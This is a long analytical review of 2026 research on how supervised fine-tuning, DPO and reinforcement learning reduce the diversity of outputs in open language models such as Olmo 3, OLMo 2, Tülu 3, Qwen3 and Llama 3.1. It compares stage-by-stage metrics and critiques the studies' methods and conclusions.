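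Karouzos and colleagues argue that easier tasks with one dominant solution method lose the most diversity. Think-SFT kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it answered 92% of problems correctly, and 54% on MATH-Geometry, where it answered half correctly. MATH-Algebra fits this pattern reasonably well, with 76% accuracy and 37% of diversity kept. The pattern does not hold outside mathematics. Think-SFT solved 41% of the MBPP problems but kept 28% of the base model's diversity. On IFEval it followed the instructions 78% of the time and kept 55%, more than on any other task.

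The researchers are most concerned about value-laden questions, where a narrower range of answers could mean that some legitimate views disappear. Think's final diversity loss was 78% on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA, which they call the steepest of all. But diversity fell by 80% on XSum, a summarization task, and more than half of it remained on WildBench, which they also use to test whether a model imposes one perspective. It therefore isn't clear that value-laden questions as a group lose more diversity than others.

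The steep falls on TruthfulQA and PRISM still matter, though for different reasons. The narrowing on TruthfulQA did not make the model more truthful, since 10.0% of the base model's first answers were correct, compared with 8.6% for the final Think model. On PRISM, a low SBERT distance could mean that the model always takes the same side, or that every answer gives a similar overview of both sides. In the second case, each answer may contain more views than a typical answer from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics can't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

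The lineages behaved almost identically in creative writing. Stories were the base model's most varied output, with an SBERT distance of 0.540 and about 6.9 effectively different stories among 16. Both final models fell to a distance of about 0.20 and about 2.6 effectively different stories. The loss of variety came with better writing, according to a language model judge that preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

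Most of the loss in both lineages came at SFT, which removed 56 points for Think and 49 for Instruct. DPO removed only 6 and 9 more. Peeperkorn and colleagues, who also studied stories, found the sharpest drop at DPO in other models. This suggests that the stage responsible for most of the loss can vary even within one kind of task.

### Why diversity rose again in Instruct-SFT

The −38 for Instruct combines two supervised runs, because Instruct-SFT started from Think-SFT. The average over the 15 tasks fell from 100% to 38% during Think's SFT, rose to 62% during Instruct's SFT, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RL. Instruct's largest drop therefore occurred during the SFT run it shares with Think.

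SFT can increase diversity by training the model directly on answers that have almost disappeared, which RLHF rarely revives. Suppose that Think-SFT names an oak 97% of the time and the next dataset contains as many pines as oaks. The loss is then high on every pine, so training raises the probability of "pine" until the two words are about equally likely.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery both to Instruct's wider range of sources and to the effect of further training on a narrowed model. They report that Instruct-SFT regained a median of 40% of the diversity Think-SFT had lost. Measured by SBERT distance, it regained 40% to 89% on the three summarization tasks, the three mathematics tasks, TruthfulQA and CRUXEval, but at most 16% on the other seven tasks. On two of those seven, IFEval and WildBench, its outputs became even less varied than Think-SFT's.

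The seven tasks with little or no recovery include stories, general instructions and contested topics. If answers from more sources had restored the diversity, these open-ended tasks should have been among those that recovered most.

Lower quality also seems to explain part of the recovery. On GSM8K, 92% of Think-SFT's answers were correct, compared with 73% of Instruct-SFT's, and wrong answers add variety. On CNN/DM, the judge preferred Think-SFT's summary to the human-written reference 97% of the time, but Instruct-SFT's only 20% of the time. On TL;DR, however, the rates were 32% for Think-SFT and 72% for Instruct-SFT, so quality can't explain all of the recovery.

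The shared history makes it hard to isolate the effect of the Instruct data. Some narrowing from the Think stage may remain in Instruct-SFT, making its diversity lower than it would be without that stage. The best comparison would be a model trained on the Instruct data directly from the base model. Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate version without the Think stage, but they compared its benchmark scores, not its diversity.

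### Reward training without a supervised stage

The six RL-Zero models kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity, so reward training doesn't always cause a large loss. The small change at Think's RL stage therefore isn't only because SFT had left no diversity to remove.

Some models lost much more diversity than the average. On Alpaca, the code version kept 56% of the base model's diversity, the instruction-following version 55% and the general chat version 49%, while the other three models kept 97% or more. The judge preferred the general chat version's answers to the base model's 77% of the time, so in this case reward training alone improved the answers but halved their diversity, much as SFT did.

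An outlier, CRUXEval, also raises the average for the instruction-following model, whose answers on that task were twice as varied as the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues report that the model kept 99% of the base model's diversity overall, and suggest that rewards for following a format narrow a model less than rewards for passing code tests. Without CRUXEval, the figure drops to 93%.

RL-Zero may also have stayed about as diverse as the base model because reward training changed its behavior so little. The six models answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On WritingPrompts, the judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected if the models were equally good.

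The clearest exception is the Olmo 3.1 code version. It solved 67% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, far more than the base model, and its average distance was also slightly higher (0.439 against 0.411). This is better evidence that reward training can improve a model without reducing its overall diversity, but it comes from one model and one task. The study also omitted the mixed-domain RL-Zero version, which is the closest match to Think's RL stage.

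### Answers with the reasoning suppressed

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers and Instruct does not, so the format could explain some of the difference between them. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning in all three Think checkpoints with the empty reasoning section. If the reasoning was leading every sample to the same answer, removing it should have restored diversity.

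Switching off the reasoning sharply reduced accuracy. In the final Think model, accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points on IFEval, 18 on GSM8K, 20 on MBPP, 28 on MATH-Algebra and 32 on both HumanEval and MATH-Geometry. Karouzos and colleagues report that diversity did not recover on any task. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the model's weights and that users can't undo it by switching off the reasoning.

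The paper's own scores support this on most tasks. Across the 12 tasks other than summarization, the final model's average distance was 0.118 both with and without the reasoning. The strongest cases are Alpaca and PRISM, because the model's answers there were almost as good without the reasoning. The judge preferred Think to the base model 84% of the time on Alpaca with the reasoning and 85% without it. On PRISM, the figures were 94% and 89%. Removing the reasoning raised the average distance only from 0.146 to 0.161 on Alpaca and from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM, still far below the base model's 0.319 and 0.408.

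Summarization is the exception. The final model's distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on TL;DR, from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN/DM and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. Karouzos and colleagues mention only smaller gains, on WritingPrompts (0.046) and IFEval (0.025). But quality fell on all three summarization tasks. On CNN/DM, the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it, about the same as the base model (48%). Some of the extra variety could therefore come from worse summaries.

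Summarization is also where Instruct-SFT kept much more diversity than Think-SFT, so the exception affects the comparison between the lineages. This table gives SBERT distances at the SFT stage for these tasks and for three others with large gaps.

| Task | Base model | Think-SFT | Think-SFT, reasoning suppressed | Instruct-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.353 | 0.168 | 0.293 | 0.268 |
| CNN/DM | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.249 | 0.223 |
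| XSum | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.282 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.066 | 0.132 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.327 |
| CRUXEval | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.218 |

Suppressing the reasoning removes the whole gap between Think-SFT and Instruct-SFT on TL;DR and CNN/DM, and more than half of it on XSum. It makes almost no difference on the other three tasks. The researchers' statement that format does not confound the comparison is therefore reasonable for mathematics, TruthfulQA and CRUXEval, but not for summarization.

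The test also puts the model in a situation it was not trained for, as Karouzos and colleagues point out. Think's training examples contained reasoning, so its behaviour with an empty reasoning section may not match that of a model trained to answer directly. And the test removes reasoning only at the time of use. Training on long reasoning traces could still have changed the weights in a way that narrows the model's outputs, even when it skips the reasoning.

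### Does the training data decide where the loss falls?

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lineages to their training data. Two teacher models wrote Think's training answers, which covered a limited range, so SFT removed most of the diversity and DPO had little left to remove. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, kept more diversity at SFT and lost it at DPO. Both ended at a similar level, so in their view data composition determines when a model reaches its lowest diversity but has little effect on how low that is.

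The results for individual tasks support the claim that DPO removes the diversity SFT leaves. On the four tasks where Instruct had lost 10% or less of its diversity by the end of SFT (CRUXEval, TruthfulQA and the two MATH sets), DPO removed a further 42 to 63 points. On the seven where it had already lost more than 45%, DPO removed only 2 to 15. GSM8K is an exception, since DPO increased diversity by 21 points before RL reduced it by 37.

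The evidence that the number of teachers explains the diversity lost in SFT is much weaker. Ettinger and colleagues used QwQ-32B for most of the answers to mathematics, coding and format-constrained prompts, and DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety, so Think learned mainly from a single model for each kind of request. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as Instruct's sources, but the mix may be narrower, because Ettinger and colleagues report replacing answers from the older GPT models with new ones from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 wrote most of the final dataset, the number of teachers alone can't explain the gap between the two lineages.

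The variety of answers in the training data doesn't predict the loss of diversity well either. Think's SFT data included up to 16 different answers to many of its mathematics and coding prompts, but did not repeat its chat prompts. Yet Think-SFT lost more of the base model's diversity on coding (73% on HumanEval and 72% on MBPP) than on chat (56% on Alpaca and 52% on WildBench). The answers to the repeated prompts may have been too similar to help, since most came from one teacher model and much of the code had to pass tests.

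The lineages also differ in these ways:

- About 72% of Think's SFT examples are mathematics, science or code, while Instruct's data include about 229,000 examples of using external tools.
- Think's scored answers come after hidden reasoning, whereas Instruct has to do any working in the answer itself, so the metric compares somewhat different kinds of text.
- Ettinger and colleagues designed Instruct's DPO data to encourage concise answers, which could explain part of its larger DPO loss.
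- Instruct's RL stage used a different and larger set of prompts than Think's, with 171,950 in total.

Any of these could change the stage at which diversity falls. The similar end points are also weak evidence of a common lower limit on diversity, because Instruct inherited Think-SFT's weights and DPO trained both lineages to prefer answers from the same Qwen model.

Karouzos and colleagues say in places that data composition "co-varies" with the loss of diversity, and they leave direct tests to future work. Elsewhere they state that training data determine the loss, and they advise developers to avoid distilling from only one or two teachers. The advice is plausible, but no experiment in the study changed the data alone. A direct test would start several SFT runs from the base model with the same prompts and the same number of answers, vary only how many models wrote the answers, and then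 apply identical DPO to each. It would also need more than one model family, since all 13 checkpoints come from Olmo 3 7B.

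## Stage measurements in OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and other open models

OLMo 2 7B has a simpler training history than Olmo 3 Instruct, with one round of SFT before DPO and RLVR. Khoriaty and colleagues measured all four checkpoints and found that SFT removed more diversity than DPO and RLVR combined.

### OLMo 2 7B

The table gives their in-context metric (coherence multiplied by remaining surprise) for the prompts left after length matching. The spread is the standard deviation across prompts.

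| Checkpoint | AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | Spread | NoveltyBench (39 prompts) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.481 | 0.030 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.084 | 0.369 | 0.085 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.072 | 0.312 | 0.082 |
| Final (RLVR) | 0.281 | 0.071 | 0.303 | 0.086 |

SFT accounts for 76% of the total fall on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench. DPO accounts for most of the rest.

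Khoriaty and colleagues preregistered three predictions: the base model would be more diverse than the SFT checkpoint, the SFT checkpoint more diverse than the DPO checkpoint, and the base model more diverse than the final checkpoint. They tested each with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two checkpoints prompt by prompt using the direction and relative size of each difference. They multiplied each p-value by three because running several tests raises the chance of a false positive.

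The paper's text describes all three differences as significant on both prompt sets, but its table gives p = 1.0 for SFT against DPO on AlpacaEval. That value is almost certainly a mistake, because the average fall between those two checkpoints was 0.044, or 0.68 standard deviations of the prompt-by-prompt differences. The fall from DPO to the final model was 0.23 standard deviations on the same 150 prompts, yet the table gives it p = 0.004. A test that detects the smaller fall should also detect one three times as large. On the full set of prompts, with uncut answers, Khoriaty and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹³ for all three predictions. For the DPO result, it is better to cite that figure or recompute the test from the published outputs.

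Part of the fall in diversity at SFT may come from the change in format, because only the tuned checkpoints received a chat template. Statistical significance can't separate this effect from that of training. The falls at DPO and RLVR aren't affected, because the checkpoints compared at those stages all received the template.

The metric itself also limits what the base model's score can show. If earlier answers give the scoring model no help in predicting the next one, the remaining surprise equals the average surprise of a single answer, h, and coherence is 2 to the power of −h. The score is then

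score = h × 2^(−h).

This expression peaks at about 0.53, when h is 1.44 bits per byte, and stays above 0.47 for any h between 0.9 and 2.2. The base model's 0.481 is therefore close to the highest score that unrelated answers can normally reach. That may be why the base model's score was the same on both prompt sets and varied little between prompts. A base model with more varied output would score about the same.

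The expression also falls when each answer becomes more predictable by itself. Ten unrelated answers would score 0.53 at h = 1.5 and 0.35 at h = 0.5. This drop of a third is about as large as the 32% drop that SFT caused on AlpacaEval.

The surprise curves suggest that the gap comes at least partly from answers that resemble one another, and not only from predictable prose. Khoriaty and colleagues report that the curves of all three tuned checkpoints lie below the base model's from the second answer onward. They don't claim this for the first answer, whose surprise depends only on how predictable a single answer is. The paper has no table of remaining surprise and coherence for each checkpoint, so readers can't calculate how much each cause contributed from its published averages.

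EAD and SBERT distance also correlated positively with the in-context metric on the same prompts. But each correlation pools all four checkpoints, so it could be strong even if the metrics agree only on the large difference between the base model and the tuned models. The correlations therefore don't confirm how much of the diversity loss each stage caused.

### Base and instruct models in three families

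*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) measured base and instruct models from three families on 100 curated NoveltyBench prompts. It tested no SFT checkpoints, so its results give only the total loss of diversity from base to instruct. The table gives distinct_k for each model. The last two columns are for the instruct model after further DPO training, on pairs chosen either for quality or for diversity.

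| Model | Base | Instruct | Instruct + quality DPO | Instruct + diversity DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 |

The base models are about equally varied, but the instruct models differ. Qwen3 lost 71% of its distinct answers, Llama 3.1 lost 41% and Olmo 3 lost 32%. The 95% confidence intervals for Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 overlap, so only Qwen3 clearly differs from the others. When Samuel and colleagues asked Qwen3 to invent a monster for an underground game world, all ten attempts described a translucent child spirit, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmerwraith.

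In the further training, the effect of DPO depended heavily on the preference pairs. For the quality version, Samuel and colleagues marked whichever answer a reward model scored higher as the preferred one. Training on these pairs left Qwen3's diversity unchanged and lowered Llama 3.1's from 5.16 to 3.67. Olmo 3's diversity fell slightly, but within the margin of error.

To build the diversity version, they drew 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the instruct model for each of about 5,500 open-ended prompts. The instruct model rewrote every base-model answer in its own style while keeping the subject. After removing unsafe and low-scoring answers, they paired answers with similar reward scores. In each pair, they preferred the answer that was less like its closest match among the remaining answers.

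This training raised distinct_k in all three families and recovered between 55% and 72% of the difference between the instruct and base models. The gain depended on how the answers were paired. When Samuel and colleagues paired the filtered answers for Olmo 3 at random, distinct_k was 5.76, barely above the instruct model's 5.57. An earlier method, DivPO, also favors diverse answers but measures diversity by how improbable the text is. It produced no gain in any family.

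DPO can therefore increase or reduce diversity. The drops at the DPO stage in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 partly reflect their developers' choice of preference data, and the same algorithm could produce a smaller or larger drop with different data.

The gains came with some lower scores. Qwen3's score on MTBench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 7.45 to 7.04, and Llama 3.1 obeyed 68% of IFEval's instructions instead of 74%. The results come from single training runs. The base models are also an imperfect target, since they obeyed between 9% and 35% of the IFEval instructions, and some of their distinct answers were probably unusable.

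### Similarity between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different models grow more alike during post-training by comparing the answers of Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct checkpoints at each stage. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers to the same prompt was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR.

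These figures compare answers from different models and do not measure the variety within each model. If one model always answers "Name a tree" with "oak" and another always answers "pine", neither has any variety, but their answers always differ. If both models instead chose evenly among the same ten trees, each would be varied, but two answers from different models would differ no more often than two answers from the same model.

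For embedding distance, an exact formula connects the two quantities. If all embeddings have length 1 and distance is one minus cosine similarity, then

between-model distance = average within-model distance + ½ × (gap between the two models' mean embeddings)².

The distance between two models falls if either model becomes less varied or if their typical answers move closer together. Qiu and colleagues measured 18 current models and found an average distance of 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models. So variation within models accounts for 57% of the average distance between them, and differences in their typical answers account for the remaining 0.075.

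The formula also implies that the average within-model distance of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 is at most 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. These limits don't show how much variety DPO removed, because both models could have had a within-model distance of 0.15 throughout while their typical answers moved closer together. Qiu and colleagues plotted the within-model distances for each stage but did not report their values.

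Responses from the same model can become more alike while responses from different models become less alike. Qiu and colleagues compared 2024 and 2026 releases from five model families on 25 measures of content and form. From the earlier releases to the later ones, distances within models changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of them. For example, the typical difference in how common a response's words are fell from 0.097 to 0.080 within models and rose from 0.138 to 0.183 between them.

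SFT also gave Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 different habits of presentation, which later stages changed unevenly. After RLVR, the two models differed more than after SFT in their use of headers and of stock opening and closing phrases, but less in how densely they used lists. An embedding of the whole answer captures little of this. In the study's test with human raters, embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with judgements of similar meaning, but at only 0.140 (not statistically significant) with judgements of similar form.

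The study's handling of base models is more useful. Qiu and colleagues gave each base model three worked examples before the prompt, in versions with and without formatting such as lists and bold text. They then used a language model to discard outputs that were off topic or unfinished, or that contained stray text.

| Model | Discarded, examples without formatting | Discarded, examples with formatting | Discarded after RLVR |
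|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 24% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model of Tülu 3) | 18% | 9% | 1.7% |

Even with worked examples, a base model produced many more unusable outputs than a tuned model, so the researchers used the base models as a reference point and drew their conclusions from the later checkpoints. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the OLMo 2 base model no examples and didn't filter its outputs by relevance, so their base score probably includes at least as many unusable outputs.

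### Supervised training toward one view

Released checkpoints differ in data, training time and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of SFT. Dierking and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, but they measured which side of a disagreement a model takes, not how much its text varies. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group. They trained models to choose one side and held out some questions, including all those about work and family.

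SFT narrowed the models' choices. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions, even when the model had at first leaned the other way. The models also took the trained side more often when they answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 produced the same kind of narrowing. The experiment can't rank the three methods, because Dierking and colleagues had no common scale for how much training each method applied. It does show that SFT can cause a strong preference for one view without any reward signal. The SFT data was deliberately one-sided, with a single correct answer to every question, so an ordinary instruction dataset probably has a weaker effect.

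### The families side by side

The next table gives results for open-ended prompts. The OLMo 2 rows use the in-context metric, and the Olmo 3 rows with stage figures use the SBERT distances that Karouzos and colleagues measured. The distinct_k rows come from Samuel and colleagues. Changes are in percentage points of the base model's score, and "kept" is the share that remains in the final model. Rounding can cause a difference of one point.

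| Model | Prompts | Metric | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | General instructions | In-context | −32 | −9 | −1 | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B | NoveltyBench | In-context | −23 | −12 | −2 | 63% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | General instructions | SBERT | −56 | −7 | +9 | 46% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | General instructions | SBERT | −47 | −15 | −2 | 35% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Stories | SBERT | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
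| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Stories | SBERT | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | NoveltyBench | distinct_k | not measured | not measured | not measured | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | NoveltyBench | distinct_k | not measured | not measured | not measured | 59% |
| Qwen3 4B | NoveltyBench | distinct_k | not measured | not measured | not measured | 29% |

Comparisons within one study are the most reliable, since the metric stays the same. Samuel and colleagues used the same prompts for all three families, so the gap between Qwen3 and the other two is a difference between models. The two OLMo 2 rows show an effect of the prompts, since SFT removed less diversity on NoveltyBench than on general instructions, and DPO removed slightly more. Only 39 NoveltyBench prompts remained after length matching, so this difference could change with the full set.

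Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. Olmo 3 Instruct kept 35% of the base model's diversity on general instructions, measured by SBERT distance, and 68% on NoveltyBench, measured by distinct_k. Because the model is the same, the 33-point gap must come from the prompts, the metric and the sampling settings. That gap is almost as large as the 39-point gap between Qwen3 and Olmo 3 in a single study, so a ranking of model families assembled from different papers would mean very little.

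The same caution applies to OLMo 2's smaller loss of diversity during SFT. Its SFT data may have preserved more variety than Olmo 3's, but the two studies also differ in temperature, answer length and metric. The in-context metric has a ceiling, so it does not capture some of a base model's variety.

SFT caused the largest fall in all six rows with stage figures, but this is not a general rule for open-ended text. In the story-writing results of Peeperkorn and colleagues, the steepest drop came at DPO. In OLMo 2 itself, the British-spelling measure of Kou and colleagues fell slightly more at DPO than at SFT. That measure tracks how a model adapts to its user, and post-training can reduce this adaptation and the variety of the model's answers at different stages.

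The RL stage changed diversity little in most rows, and the largest change was an increase. The figures for DPO and RL are also more reliable than those for SFT, because the tuned checkpoints can all use a chat template and seldom fail to answer. A better comparison of SFT across families would use one protocol for every base model and SFT checkpoint. An easy first step would be to calculate SBERT distances from the published OLMo 2 outputs. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 could then be compared on the same metric, but the differences in temperature and answer length would remain.

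## Does supervised tuning create favourite answers or strengthen existing ones

In the running example, the base model outputs "oak" four times out of ten and the SFT checkpoint outputs it seven times, so supervised fine-tuning has strengthened an existing favourite. If the SFT checkpoint had instead given seven answers of "ginkgo", which the base model never output, training would have created a new favourite. Any metric that counts answers would fall by the same amount in both cases, so stage measurements like those for Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 can't show which one happened.

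If a favourite answer comes from the SFT data, developers can look for the examples responsible and change them. But if SFT mainly strengthens favourites from pretraining, more varied examples may help little.

Creating a favourite answer overlaps with strengthening an existing one, because a base model gives some probability to almost every answer. Its favourite can also change with the wording of the prompt. Several studies from 2026 disagree on the question, partly because some tried one wording and others tried a hundred.

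### Why short answers help

For prompts such as "Name a tree" or "Give me a random number between 1 and 30", researchers can use exact matching to track whether one answer's share rises from checkpoint to checkpoint. Embedding distance can't show this.

Random-number prompts have the further advantage of a known ideal result, in which each of N numbers has a probability of 1/N. But findings about trees and numbers may not apply to stories or advice.

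### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh ran the 96 one-word prompts on open checkpoints, with 20 answers per prompt, and calculated each checkpoint's answer entropy. A second measure, surprisal, shows how unusual a checkpoint's answers are compared with those of the 105 models in the main study:

surprisal = −log₂ [(times the other models gave this answer + 1) / (number of their answers + number of distinct answers)].

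Suppose the other models gave 840 answers to "Name a tree", 798 of them "oak", and there are 15 distinct answers in all. "Oak" then has a surprisal of 0.1 bits, and a tree no other model named has a surprisal of 9.7 bits. A checkpoint's score is the average surprisal of all its answers.

| Model | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Answer entropy (bits) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
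| Olmo 3.1 32B | Surprisal (bits) | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Share giving the other models' top answer | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Answer entropy (bits) | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Surprisal (bits) | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Share giving the other models' top answer | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Answer entropy (bits) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
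| Tülu 3 8B | Surprisal (bits) | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Share giving the other models' top answer | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest change on every measure came at SFT. In the 32B model, entropy fell from the equivalent of about nine equally likely answers to between two and three. Its answers also became much more like those of other models, so it lost variety while moving toward the common answers. Tülu 3 followed the same pattern at SFT but then moved slightly away from the common answers.

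Two biases affect the base figures. Parikh sampled the base models by raw completion, so part of the change at SFT comes from learning to answer at all. The sample size biases the figures in the opposite direction, because 20 answers can't have an entropy above log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Tülu's base model is close to that limit at 3.92 bits, so its entropy would probably be higher with more samples.

### What the base model already ranks first

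To separate preference from the ability to answer, Parikh took the most common answers in the main study, about six per category, and measured the probability of each one under each checkpoint. The measurement included only these answers. Parikh prompted the base models in a plain question-and-answer format and the tuned models in their chat format.

The base models ranked the other models' top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with about 17% expected by chance. SFT did not raise this rate, which was 68% for the 32B model both before and after tuning, but it did strengthen the preference. In the 32B model, the top answer's share of the candidates' total probability rose from 44% to 58%.

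This is good evidence that many favourites exist before supervised training. It also suggests that SFT mainly affected outputs outside the candidate list. If the top answer had 44% of the candidates' probability and 23% of the base model's sampled answers, the candidates together made up about half of those answers. The same calculation for the SFT checkpoint gives 93%. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from different prompt formats, but it implies that SFT removed most off-topic outputs and rare answers, and did less to strengthen the leading answer.

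The readout has limits. The base models preferred a different candidate in 32% to 44% of categories. The total could also stay at 68% if SFT made a model adopt the common answer in some categories and drop it in an equal number of others. Because the candidates came from other models' answers, the readout can't detect a new favourite that only this model has.

It is unclear where the base models' preferences come from. They don't simply follow word frequency, since the top answer was the most common word among the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models in the main study answered "potato" only 4 times out of 828 when asked for a vegetable.

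### The case of "serendipity"

The clearest candidate for a favourite that SFT created is "serendipity", which made up 46% of answers to the prompt "Pick a word" across the main study. The models gave 122 different words, and "serendipity" ranked 113th among them by frequency in ordinary text.

Parikh asked each Olmo 3.1 32B checkpoint for a word 200 times. "Serendipity" appeared in none of the base model's 199 valid answers but was the SFT checkpoint's most common answer, at 27 of 198 (14%). Its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. The 7B Olmo and Tülu models did not produce it in 50 attempts at any stage.

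The base model may have had some tendency to say the word even though it never did in 199 samples. If the word's probability were 1.5%, it would still be absent from all 199 about one time in twenty. SFT would then have strengthened an existing answer roughly ninefold rather than created one. Reading the word's probability from the base model would settle which happened.

Parikh also searched the SFT data and found "serendipity" in 395 of 2.15 million examples. A simulated random-word tool in the data returns it 21 times, more than any other word. Parikh treats this as a correlation and proposes training a model with and without those examples.

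The search may also have covered only part of the relevant data. The size of the searched dataset and its tool-use examples match the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, whose supervised run started from Think-SFT. If these are the Instruct checkpoints, "serendipity" could have become a favourite during the earlier Think run. Asking Think-SFT for a word 200 times would show which run made it a favourite.

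### Random choices and the crystal analogy

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare post-training to crystal formation. In their analogy, the base model is a liquid, because different prompts bring out very different distributions of answers. SFT is "nucleation", in which the model adopts one distribution that the base model already had, as a liquid solidifies around a seed crystal. DPO and RL are "settling", in which probability concentrates further on the same answers.

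The researchers tested OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B on 15 tasks with a fixed set of valid answers, such as rolling a die or picking a digit or a prime number under 50. For each task, they began the model's reply with one of 100 phrases, some playful ("drum roll") and some formal, and sampled until they had 2,000 valid answers per phrase.

The analysis has three steps:

1. Find the seed. This is the base model's distribution, out of the 100, that is closest on average to the SFT checkpoint's distributions. Distance here means the average squared difference between probabilities.
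2. Divide the largest distance between the seed and any SFT distribution by the largest distance between the seed and any base distribution. A low ratio means that the SFT checkpoint stays near the seed whatever the opening phrase.
3. Keep the most likely answers in the seed, up to 90% of its probability, and add up the probability that each later checkpoint gives to them.

The ratio fell sharply at SFT in both models, so the opening phrase almost stopped affecting the answer. The probability on the seed's main answers rose through the training stages to about 1.43 times the base level for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3. Later training therefore mostly stayed within the range that SFT had set.

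The claim that the seed was "already there" is weaker than these results suggest. Samanta and colleagues chose the seed after seeing the SFT checkpoint's answers, and the best match among 100 varied distributions will often be fairly close. Choosing the seed before training would be a stronger test, which they leave to future work.

The third step can also miss a change of favourite. Suppose the seed answers 7 with probability 50%, 3 with 20%, 4 with 15% and 8 with 10%. All four count as main answers, so a later model that always answered 8 would score 100%, even though the seed's favourite was 7.

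The pattern did not hold for random numbers between 1 and 500, where the probability on the seed's main answers fell. For random colours and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 phrases produced a usable seed, so the researchers used the SFT checkpoint's average distribution instead. That substitute can show whether later stages concentrate the distribution, but not whether the base model contained it.

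They also found that a seed from one model family's base model predicted the other family's behaviour after SFT. They describe the two training pipelines as independent and conclude that the seed depends on the task and data rather than the model. But OLMo 2's SFT data came from the Tülu 3 mixture, so the pipelines are closely related. Similar favourites after SFT could come from the shared examples as easily as from something the two base models have in common.

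### Adding metaphors to the training data

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) changed the SFT data. They argue that pretraining creates the favourite answers and that SFT can reveal or strengthen them but not introduce new ones.

They started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions and answers with no metaphors. After filtering, 950 examples remained. To teach the format, they added 30 metaphors on unrelated topics that used none of the images they planned to study. They then asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

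The model developed clear favourites for most topics, although the training data did not contain the images it favoured. In further runs, the researchers added one metaphor per topic to the training data, using either an image that the first run had produced or a food image that it had not, such as "Time is a sandwich". The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table below shows the results of a repeat that trained all the weights. Its last three columns show how often the tuned model used the leading image.

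| Topic | Leading image | No added metaphor | Leading image added once | Food image added once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | Photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt | Shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | Map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | Seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

A single example using the leading image raised that image's share on four of the five topics. The food images never appeared in the answers. In the LoRA runs, the gain depended on how common the image had been. Adding the most frequent image gave it 48% to 92% of answers, while adding the sixth most frequent gave it 1% to 12%.

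When Fortier and colleagues put five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor into the training data, the model did learn to use it. Their conclusion that SFT can't introduce a favourite therefore holds for one copy, but a large dataset may contain thousands of similar answers. They regard even one copy as a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their SFT data.

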